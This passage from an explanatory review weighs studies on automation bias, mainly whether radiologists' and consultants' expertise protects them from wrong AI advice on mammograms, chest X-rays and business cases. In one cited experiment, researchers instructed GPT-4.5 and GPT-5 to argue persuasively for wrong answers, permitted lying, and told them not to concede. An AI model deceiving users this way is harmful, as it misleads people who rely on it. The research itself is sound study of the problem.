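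If that is right, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the conversation, at least in a way the researchers counted, so its persuasive replies to challenges can't explain those consultants' mistakes.

None of the accounts reports how many of the 72 changed their minds. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' article, says the flood of unrequested data "could" lead people to override their expert judgment. Measuring whether that happened would require knowing what each consultant believed before and after the challenge. The final accuracy of the 72 would also be hard to interpret, because people who challenge an answer may already have spotted something wrong with it.

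### Advisers that are wrong every time

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how often people changed their answers after a conversation with an AI. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone takes a rock out of a floating canoe and puts it in the pool. It falls, but most people in a pilot group got this wrong.

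Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and could change their answer. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

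The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant was right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

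The figures for unsure participants look worse than they are, because the adviser's answer to the fifth question was correct for about half of them, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The last two rows are a clearer test, because everyone started with the right answer and the adviser was always wrong. Among people without feedback whose adviser had been wrong all along, 48% gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, so their relative self-reliance was 52%.

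Four wrong answers in a row from the adviser made no detectable difference to how much people without feedback relied on it, even though they didn't accept everything it argued. In the third experiment, when participants without feedback disagreed with the adviser on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting its false claims didn't make them more sceptical on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Similarly, a consultant who finds one mistake in GPT-4's analysis might correct it and still trust the rest.

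These percentages may not hold for consultants. GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade, whereas GPT-4 in the BCG experiment was not. Participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one American university, and none had a financial stake in their answers, while the consultants' bonuses depended partly on taking part. The instructions may have inflated the rates, but Jones and colleagues note that an AI might be more persuasive when its mistakes are unintentional.

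### Whether knowing the subject helped

Participants rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident and more often right on their first answers, so the ratings reflected some real knowledge. But higher ratings did not predict greater resistance to the adviser in physics or logic, and in probability, people with higher ratings were slightly easier to persuade. Across all three subjects combined, self-rated expertise had no significant effect on persuasion (p = 0.40).

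Expertise raised unaided accuracy but did not measurably raise relative self-reliance. If that is right, people who know more would still be more accurate than others after wrong advice, but their accuracy would drop by more percentage points.

The experiments were not designed to test whether expertise protects people, and two features made such an effect hard to detect. First, the range of expertise was narrow. Only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced" and 19% were "None", so few participants could be called experts in physics. Second, the researchers chose the fifth question separately for each participant. In the third experiment, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so both novices and the most knowledgeable participants defended what they knew best. In ordinary work, experts are right and confident about many more questions than novices are,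 and the selection removed most of that advantage.

Knowledge of the particular question did help. Pooling all four experiments, the researchers estimated that a false argument would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. Confidence made much less difference among people who were initially wrong. A true argument persuaded 83% of those who were 50% confident and 77% of those who were 90% confident. Confidence alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, though, because 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

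Jones and colleagues conclude that expertise may matter less than a willingness to think carefully. They base this on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points less likely to switch answers. After the researchers corrected for testing many traits, the link remained significant for changes in confidence but fell just short of significance for switching. Even at face value, the 4-point difference is much smaller than the effect of feedback, which cut switching by 27 points among confident participants whose adviser was always wrong.

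### Checking outside the conversation

The BCG researchers advise people to check an AI's claims outside the chat. The third experiment offers some support for this advice. On the fifth question, 42% of people switched to the adviser's wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint that gave only the answer.

But conversation also helped people accept right answers. Among participants without feedback who disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions, those who saw only hints switched 25% of the time when the adviser was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those who had conversations switched 81% and 48% of the time. People who talk to an AI therefore benefit more from its correct advice, but are also harmed more by its errors, than people who only see its answer.

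On these figures, a person was about 1.7 times as likely to come away convinced when the adviser was right as when it was wrong. Suppose an AI is right in half of its disagreements with a user. If the user comes away convinced, the chance that the AI is right is still only about 63%. For people who started out 50% confident, the researchers estimated that a true argument was only about 1 percentage point more likely to succeed than a false one, so the conversation is close to useless to them as a check.

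Waiting for the AI to admit its mistake doesn't work much better. Across the experiments, the models conceded in only 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a false answer. About half the concessions concerned one puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where a simple contradiction makes the false answer hard to defend for long. The Kleding case had no such contradiction. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. All the models had instructions not to concede, so an ordinary assistant would probably do so more often, and perhaps sometimes when it was right.

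One way to check an AI's answer is to ask a colleague. The fourth experiment replaced the AI with another participant in some conversations. On the last question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Being persuaded by a person seems to be better evidence that an answer is right, though the difference between people and GPT-5 in this respect was not statistically significant. The human advisers were also strangers with no special knowledge. A colleague who knows the field might be a better check, or might argue for a mistake more convincingly.

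The BCG researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. On the Kleding case, a second copy of GPT-4 might not have helped, since GPT-4 gave the wrong answer even with all the materials. A judge is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the system it judges. Walsh recommends both judge agents and checking outside the chat, but reports no test of either.

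Feedback was the most effective outside check in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but participants received unusually good feedback, learning the correct answer within minutes from a source they had no reason to doubt. A consultant might wait years to find out whether an investment paid off, and even then might not know whether the recommendation was the reason.

Feedback can also leave people more exposed to a rare error. When the adviser had been right four times and participants knew it, 67% gave up a confident, correct answer on the fifth question, compared with 38% without feedback. Someone who checks an AI's work carefully and keeps finding it correct may be less ready for the case it gets wrong. Checking the case at hand protects against this. Domain expertise may matter more for this checking than in an argument with the AI, because experts can check faster and are more likely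 to get it right.

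## Mammograms with deliberately wrong AI suggestions

A radiologist can check an AI's suggested reading of a mammogram against the image, and experience should make this check quicker and more reliable. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by giving wrong suggestions to 27 radiologists, some with a few months of practice reading mammograms and others with more than a decade.

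Radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), where 1 means no abnormality, 2 benign, 3 probably benign, 4 suspicious, and 5 probably cancer. Category 0 means more imaging is needed first, and category 6 means a biopsy has already proven cancer. Doctors use the category to decide what to do next, though it is not a diagnosis, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society whose journal published the experiment.

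### The experiment

Each radiologist read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 mammograms were a training set in which every suggestion was correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The suggested category was wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* gives the time the radiologists had spent interpreting mammograms, while AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) gives longer figures, which probably count all their years in radiology.

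| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of radiologists | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Average time reading mammograms | 5 months | 13 months | 10.8 years |
| Average experience overall | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Correct when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Gap | 59.9 points | 56.5 points | 36.8 points |

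When the suggestion was right, the least and most experienced groups differed in accuracy by only 2.6 points, despite a ten-year gap in practice. Real AI tools may narrow differences in skill in a similar way. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, describes a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists.

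When the suggestion was wrong, the moderately experienced radiologists did only 5 points better than the inexperienced ones. Based on the published standard deviations, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. The two groups were only eight months apart in mammography practice, so the experiment provides little evidence about what several years of practice would add.

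The very experienced radiologists were right on five or six of the 12 misleading mammograms, compared with two or three for the inexperienced. Their advantage was probably between 13 and 39 percentage points. But they still got most of these mammograms wrong, despite averaging more than 15 years in the field. Thomas Dratsch, the lead author, told RSNA that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the highly experienced ones.

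### Compared with copying every suggestion

Someone who accepted every AI suggestion on the 40 test mammograms would have been right on 28, or 70%. The accuracy figures in the table work out to about 62% across those 40 mammograms for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would therefore have done better by copying the AI, and the most experienced group about equally well.

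The very experienced radiologists matched the AI's 70% accuracy even though they often overruled it. Out of every 100 mammograms in the test, they corrected about 14 of the AI's errors but got about 12 wrong that the AI had got right. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about 6 and got about 14 wrong that the AI had got right. Some of the cases where only the AI was right were probably matters of judgement, since neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. Still, the experienced group's advantage came mostly from catching more wrong suggestions, as they rejected right ones almost as often as the beginners did.

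### Confidence and the pull towards higher categories

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of 9 out of 10 and their own skill at BI-RADS ratings at 2. They were also less confident in their ratings than the other two groups were. Given those beliefs, following the AI was reasonable, and the training set, in which the AI made no errors, had encouraged it. But they seldom recognised the cases where they should have overruled the AI.

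Dratsch and colleagues also scored how biased the radiologists were when the AI suggested a category that was too high. The average score was 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Both more experienced groups scored significantly lower than the inexperienced group, so a year of practice may have helped on this measure, although it made little difference to accuracy. Somewhat more experienced readers may still have given a wrong category but moved less far towards the suggestion. If the AI suggested a 5 for a benign finding, a beginner might answer 5 and a more experienced colleague 3. Both answers are wrong, but the 5 would worry the patient much more.

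Some wrong categories lead only to an extra check-up and others might delay a biopsy, but an accuracy figure treats these mistakes as equal. The experiment measured how often radiologists chose the correct category, so its results don't show how many cancers they would have missed.

### The missing unaided reading

The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the radiologists' performance with and without AI. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice therefore combines the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice. RSNA's press release says experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 45.5%, but the 82% already includes any help from right suggestions. The loss from wrong suggestions was therefore smaller than the full drop of about 37 points, unless right suggestions didn't help at all. The two figures also come from different mammograms, and the ones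 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read.

Nobody measured how accurately the radiologists would have read the misleading mammograms without AI, so the experiment can't show whether experience reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong suggestions. For example, if the inexperienced radiologists would have been right on 60% of these mammograms alone and the very experienced on 70%, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 40 points in the first group and 25 in the second. But if the unaided figures were 40% and 75%, the losses were about 20 and 30 points, so the experts lost more. The experts lost less only if their unaided accuracy was less than 25.7 points above the inexperienced group's, since 25.7 points was the gap between the two groups when the AI was wrong. The experiment does show that experienced radiologists are right more often than inexperienced ones when the AI is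 wrong.

### A simulated system that was often wrong

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, argues that the figures can't be carried over to clinics because the system was simulated, the readings had no clinical consequences, and the error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in use. In Sánchez's reading, the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

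An error rate of 30% is realistic for false positives (false alarms) but too high for false negatives (missed cancers). *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of seven studies with 447,676 screening mammograms, puts the proportion of false positives between about 11% and 72%, depending on how high the AI's score had to be before a mammogram counted as suspicious. The proportion of false negatives was 0.12% or lower, partly because few women who attend screening have cancer.

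It is unclear which way the artificial error rate biased the results. Radiologists who see many mistakes have more chances to become suspicious, so a tool that is almost always right might mislead them more when it fails. In the earlier experiments on chess and on persuasive AI advisers, people who had seen an adviser do well later followed its wrong advice. But radiologists in a clinic are responsible for real patients and might check more carefully than volunteers in an experiment.

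### Experienced readers who first worked alone

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included a reading without AI, which the 2023 experiment lacked. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool from Lunit, which marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The researchers chose a set in which the AI had missed 14 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 healthy women.

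On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell about 32 points, from 71% to 39%. In a set of 14, that is a drop from 10 cancers to between 5 and 6. The ten readers had experience similar to that of the very experienced group in the 2023 experiment, so wrong advice can clearly make experienced readers miss many more cancers. The published results can't show whether beginners would have lost more, because all ten readers were experienced and the results don't compare the more experienced with the less experienced.

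Among the healthy women for whom the AI had raised a false alarm, the readers' median specificity, the share of women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. With AI, only two did, although the tool displayed three false prompts. The highest-scoring prompt got 35 out of 100, so some readers may have taken a low score as reassurance.

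Both changes mean that the readers flagged fewer women in the second round. Every reader worked without AI first and with it second, so part of the change could come from readers becoming more cautious about recalling women, regardless of whether the AI was right on a particular case. A group that read the set twice without AI would have shown how much readers change anyway. Eye tracking also showed that the readers fixated slightly less often on the cancers the AI missed, 0.44 times a second with AI compared with 0.47 without. This fits a less thorough search, but the difference seems too small to explain why the readers found only about half as many of these cancers with AI.

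*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) had reported a similar shift with a Lunit system. Three radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and six weeks later with it. They discussed the flagged cases before deciding whom to recall. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found, so sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

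The radiologist who did all the second reads withdrew 41% of their initial flags after seeing the AI's assessment, compared with 21% for the two radiologists who shared the first reads. It is unclear whether experience explains the difference, because the paper is inconsistent about who had more. In one passage, the second reader has more than five years of breast imaging experience and the others have more than ten, but a table note describes the second reader as the more experienced. About two thirds of the withdrawals were correct, so withdrawing flags frequently doesn't necessarily mean a radiologist is reading badly.

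### Experiments that compared levels of training

The clearest recent evidence that training protects people comes from an experiment that used written cases instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 doctors training as radiologists. Ten were in their first three years of training, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

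ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional patient reports, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each report had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate. Every resident saw one version of each case, gave a BI-RADS category and recommended what to do next. Half of the residents' answers came after a misleading estimate.

| | Early residents | Advanced residents |
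|---|---|---|
| Right category with a right estimate | 57.3% | 88.0% |
| Right category with a wrong estimate | 38.7% | 85.3% |
| Right recommendation with a right estimate | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| Right recommendation with a wrong estimate | 45.3% | 89.3% |

The AI's wrong estimates made almost no difference to the advanced residents, who also seemed to tell right estimates from wrong ones. Their median confidence was 5 out of 5 in the right estimates and 1 out of 5 in the wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for early residents. This difference in confidence is better evidence of discernment than a low rate of following the AI.

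This experiment had no unaided readings either, so the gaps again combine the gain from correct estimates with the loss from wrong ones. Its results do give a hint of how much unaided skill can vary. Even with correct estimates, early residents chose the right category 31 points less often than advanced residents. If the inexperienced and very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment differed that much without AI, wrong suggestions would have lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by more points than the inexperienced group's. The advanced residents' loss was probably small, because wrong estimates could have lowered their accuracy by many points only if they were much more accurate without AI than with correct estimates.

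Residents in their last years of training resisted wrong advice much better than radiologists with a decade of mammography practice, probably in part because the residents worked from written cases. When a report describes a mass with irregular, spiky edges, a resident who has learned the classification can see that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. A radiologist reading a real mammogram has to notice the mass first, and may be unsure what its edges look like. The wrong estimates in the written cases were also far off, by a median of 41 percentage points. Experience may protect people best when an error contradicts something they can state as a rule.

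Even when residents gave the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they chose the management that matched the AI's mistake 19.4% of the time.

Two other experiments on real mammograms give mixed results. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. When the researchers deliberately made the AI's output wrong, the radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1% of cases, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. Maps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI cut the rate to about 17%. But each experience level can have included only a few of the six radiologists, so individual differences could explain the gap between levels.

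The other study, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), found no significant difference in error between radiologists with more and less experience of mammography. It is not an independent check, because the team included Dratsch and another member of his group, but its sample was much larger. Ninety-two radiologists gave BI-RADS categories for 15 pairs of breasts with a simulated AI that was wrong on 8 of its 30 suggestions. They chose the correct category 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Heatmaps and other explanations made no significant difference, unlike the maps in the six-person experiment.

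The finding on experience is weaker than it looks because the researchers seem to have let ratings that were too high cancel out ratings that were too low. They report an average error of 0.05 BI-RADS points for radiologists with little experience of AI tools and 0.06 for those with more. Without cancelling, the averages could not be that small, because radiologists got 36% of the categories wrong, each by at least one point. If the comparison by mammography experience used the same measure, a group that made many mistakes in both directions could look as accurate as one that made none. More than half of the radiologists also read fewer than 10 mammograms a week, so the sample may have included few real experts.

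The 92 radiologists had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, and they were right 61% of the time when they didn't. This figure can't replace the missing measure of unaided accuracy, because they chose when to skip the AI and did so mostly on clearly normal or clearly abnormal images. When they disagreed with the AI, they were wrong 70% of the time, so disagreement isn't necessarily a sign of expertise.

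### False alarms and missed cancers

Experience seems to help more with false alarms than with missed cancers. In the 2023 experiment, the difference in bias between beginners and experts appeared when the suggested category was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows the same pattern in an experiment on brain scans, which readers also rated without AI. When working alone, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers each rated 60% to 63% of the scans that the AI would wrongly mark as unremarkable. With the AI's false marks, this fell to 23% for the inexperienced and 47% for the moderately experienced, but stayed at 63% for the very experienced. Because the three groups' unaided ratings were similar, differences in those ratings don't explain the result.

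The experienced NHS readers also resisted false alarms, but they missed many cancers that the AI had missed. This is probably because a false alarm marks a specific place on the image, which an experienced reader can check and dismiss. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image as if the AI were not there. Experience would help them recognise a cancer they looked at, but not one they passed over because the AI hadn't marked it.

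This explanation has not been tested directly, and the written cases seem to contradict it. When the AI gave cancers a misleadingly low risk, advanced residents recommended the right management 96% of the time and early residents 48%. But a resident reading a report doesn't have to search for the cancer, so the result is compatible with the explanation. If correct, the explanation would mean that expertise protects people's judgement about a finding more than their search for one.

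Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, raises a related worry in an editorial on the NHS experiment, reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026). Experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when its performance changes after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases. An individual radiologist would be unlikely to spot a rise in missed cancers, because a scan the AI hasn't flagged looks the same to them whether the AI missed a cancer or there was none to find.

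Pesapane recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's output. An experienced reader could then finish searching before the lack of an AI flag discouraged them from looking further. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Cîrlig and colleagues in which ten residents first read mammograms alone. The residents changed their BI-RADS category after seeing the AI's output in only 9.7% of readings, though they may also have passed up some useful corrections.

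## Chest X-rays read by specialists and non-specialists

The mammogram experiments compared radiologists with other radiologists, so even the beginners had some training in reading images. Chest X-rays allow a wider comparison because emergency and internal medicine physicians often read them too, with much less training. If domain expertise protects people from AI errors, radiologists should be less likely than these other physicians to follow wrong advice about a chest X-ray.

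### Two wrong suggestions out of eight

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients. Each case came with a chest X-ray, a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis with supporting findings. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions. The researchers told some participants that the suggestions came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that they came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. For each participant, six suggestions were right and two, chosen at random, were wrong.

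Participants could accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and give another. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the participant accepted a right suggestion or rejected a wrong one, even if the replacement diagnosis was also wrong. The scores on cases with wrong advice are therefore probably too high, especially for the non-specialists, who were more likely to replace one wrong diagnosis with another.

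The paper reports the difference in physicians' accuracy between right and wrong suggestions, how many physicians accepted both wrong suggestions, and how many rejected both. The other percentages in the table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of physicians | 138 | 127 |
| Average experience | 7.2 years | 4.6 years |
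| Correct when the suggestion was right | 90% | 75% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 50% | 38% |
| Gap | 40.1 points | 37.5 points |
| Rejected both wrong suggestions | 28% | 17% |
| Accepted both wrong suggestions | 28% | 42% |

The gap is almost the same for both groups, but the non-specialists' gap was small partly because they rejected a quarter of the right suggestions. A better test is how much more often physicians accepted right suggestions than wrong ones. Radiologists did much better on this test. They accepted about 90% of the right suggestions but also about 50% of the wrong ones, a difference of 41 points. The other physicians accepted 75% and 62%, a difference of 13 points.

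Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%. The radiologists averaged about 80% and the other physicians about 66%, so the non-specialists would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

Like the 2023 mammogram experiment, this one had no unaided readings, so we don't know how much wrong advice lowered each group's score. With wrong advice, the radiologists scored about 13 points higher than the other physicians, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Given their training, their lead could easily have been larger without advice, in which case wrong advice lowered their score more than it did the other physicians'.

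### Whether the radiologists' scepticism protected them

Participants also rated each suggestion from 1 to 7 on qualities such as how useful it was and how much they trusted its source. Radiologists rated suggestions about half a point lower when they thought an AI had made them. Among the other physicians, the difference was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

This scepticism about AI did not protect the radiologists, whose accuracy did not differ significantly whether they thought the advice came from an AI or from Dr. Johnson. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought.

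The radiologists rated the quality of wrong suggestions about one point lower than that of right ones, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. So the radiologists often had some sense that a wrong suggestion was weak. Physicians in both groups were also less confident when their diagnoses were wrong, but they often accepted wrong suggestions anyway. Gaube and colleagues think that a suggested diagnosis may anchor physicians, so that they look for features that fit it instead of assessing the whole image.

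Some errors were much easier to catch than others. On one of the eight cases, both groups did fairly well even with a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy on two cases that tested known blind spots, the area behind the heart and the tops of the lungs. A radiologist who knows about these blind spots still has to remember to check them, and a suggested diagnosis gives them a reason to stop looking.

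More years of practice predicted higher accuracy among the radiologists (p = 0.003). As with tenure at BCG, this result combines cases with right and wrong suggestions, so it may mean only that experienced radiologists read X-rays better. The researchers found no characteristics, including years of experience, that predicted who would fall for wrong suggestions. However, most of the radiologists were under 35, so few had decades of practice.

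### Marking the X-ray to explain the advice

A radiologist can check a suggestion more easily if the software marks the part of the image that supports it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which 222 physicians received only correct suggestions, some with these marks and some without. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists, which was not significant (p = 0.12). With the marks, the non-specialists did about as well as the radiologists.

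The title implies that non-specialists benefit more, but the evidence for this is weak. The two gains differ by only about 2 points, and although only one is statistically significant, that doesn't show a real difference between them. The radiologists in this experiment also rated suggestions labelled as AI no lower than those labelled as human, so the scepticism in the 2021 experiment may not be a stable trait of radiologists.

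All the advice in the experiment was right, so it did not test whether marks help physicians reject wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people trust and rely on advice more even when it was wrong. Marks could still do more good than harm. Suppose they raise non-specialists' accuracy by 5.7 points when the AI is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, marks would do more harm than good only if they also lowered accuracy by more than 17 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, marks would help overall even if they led non-specialists to accept every wrong suggestion, because non-specialists already accept most wrong suggestions without marks.

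### A larger study with readings without AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how each radiologist did without AI, which the 2021 experiment could not. They analysed the readings of 140 radiologists who between them assessed 324 patients' chest X-rays for 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Most read 30 cases with AI and a different 30 without it, while the other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways. All received training on the system and saw examples of its predictions before starting.

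Radiologists and the AI each estimated the probability of each finding from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and a reference probability for that patient. If a radiologist estimated 70 and the reference was 90, the error was 20 points. The effect of AI was the radiologist's error without AI minus the error with it, so a positive number means AI helped.

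AI reduced some radiologists' errors by as much as 1.4 points and increased others' by as much as 1.3. A change of one point mattered, because the radiologists' errors without AI averaged only 6 to 14 points. The changes look small because they are averages over all 15 findings, most of which are absent from most X-rays.

The researchers used three characteristics to try to predict which radiologists would gain more from AI assistance: more than six years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, and previous experience with AI tools. None of these predicted the gains, alone or combined. Radiologists predicted to gain more by the combined model improved by 0.07 points on average, compared with 0.09 for those predicted to gain less. When the researchers instead split the radiologists by actual gain, the two halves differed by 0.83 points.

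Radiologists' unaided accuracy on these X-rays didn't predict who gained from AI either. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more in a simple analysis, but this was reversion to the mean, the same effect of luck that probably inflated the gains of BCG's weaker consultants on the shoe tasks. To avoid it, the researchers measured each radiologist's skill on some cases and the effect of AI on others, and the link between skill and gain was then no longer significant.

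Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were also more accurate with it, so comparing only their final answers would have made skill look protective against AI errors here too.

### How the size of the AI's error mattered

The accuracy of the AI's prediction was a much better guide to whether the AI helped. The table shows how radiologists' errors changed with AI, depending on how far the AI's probability was from the reference.

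| Size of the AI's error | Change in the radiologist's error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points smaller |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points larger |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points larger |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points larger |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points larger |

The largest errors did the most harm, even though radiologists might be expected to notice them more easily, because a prediction that is off by 80 points should contradict what they see on the X-ray. Predictions this wrong were very rare. The last row is based on only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in the first, and its margin of error is about 7 points either way. The pattern was clear for eight of the 15 findings but reversed for two, consolidation and bacterial pneumonia.

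Radiologists' errors grew by 2.9 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but shrank by 2.7 points when it was too low by the same amount. This may be because radiologists tended to overestimate these probabilities on their own, so a low prediction moved their estimates closer to the reference. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental mechanism from this result, because the AI's error is related to other factors, including how likely the finding really was. The result still differs from the NHS mammogram experiment, where AI made experienced readers miss more cancers but also dismiss more false alarms.

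### Why the large study and small ones can disagree about experience

In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists were right much more often than beginners when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Yu and colleagues found that experience didn't predict how AI affected radiologists' performance. Both results can be true, mainly because the studies measured different things.

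Yu and colleagues measured the average effect of AI across all its predictions, most of which were close to the reference. Experience could reduce the harm from wrong predictions without showing up in that average. In an invented example, an AI is right on 90% of cases. When it is right, less experienced radiologists gain 5 points and more experienced radiologists gain 3. When it is wrong, the less experienced lose 27 points and the more experienced lose 9. Both groups gain 1.8 points on average.

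- Less experienced: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 27 = 1.8 points gained
- More experienced: 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 points gained

AI could help both groups equally on average even if its wrong predictions hurt the less experienced group's performance three times as much. An equal average effect therefore doesn't show whether experience protects radiologists from AI errors. To find out, the researchers would have to compare how much the performance of experienced and inexperienced radiologists fell on the cases where the AI was badly wrong.

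The mammogram experiment isolated the wrong suggestions, but the experienced radiologists' lead of about 26 points includes any lead they would have had without AI. Yu and colleagues could subtract that lead in their own study.

The studies also compared different ranges of experience. Yu and colleagues split their radiologists at six years of experience, while the beginners in the mammogram experiment had read mammograms for an average of five months. If radiologists learn most of what protects them in their first year or two, a split at six years would miss the effect of that learning.

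Finally, small groups can differ by chance. The very experienced group in the mammogram experiment had only five people, and Yu and colleagues found that radiologists vary a lot in how AI affects them for reasons that experience doesn't explain. Even the large study was not very precise. If the estimates for its two groups are independent, the true difference between them could be as large as about 0.45 points in either direction, more than half the 0.83-point gap between those who gained most and least. The study shows that experience is a poor way to choose who should use AI, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect of experience.

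### How physicians reason when the AI contradicts them

Accuracy figures don't show why a physician gives up a correct diagnosis. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2020), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, asked 68 novices and 12 radiologists to think aloud as they used chest CT scans to decide whether each of three patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that makes it hard to breathe. The novices were either medical students or in their first year of clinical work, and the radiologists had an average of nine years' experience.

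Participants assessed the first patient without AI. For the other two, they also saw a table of predicted lung measurements and a recommendation, "COPD" or "NO COPD". They believed the recommendation came from an AI that was 90% accurate, but the researchers had made one of the two recommendations wrong. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so a participant who checked them could have caught the mistake.

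When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, the participants reacted in different ways.

| Reaction | What the physician did | When it led to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Kept the first diagnosis without further checks | The first diagnosis was wrong |
| Favouring the AI | Switched because they trusted the AI more than themselves | The AI was wrong |
| Self-justification | Rechecked only the evidence for the first diagnosis | The first diagnosis was wrong |
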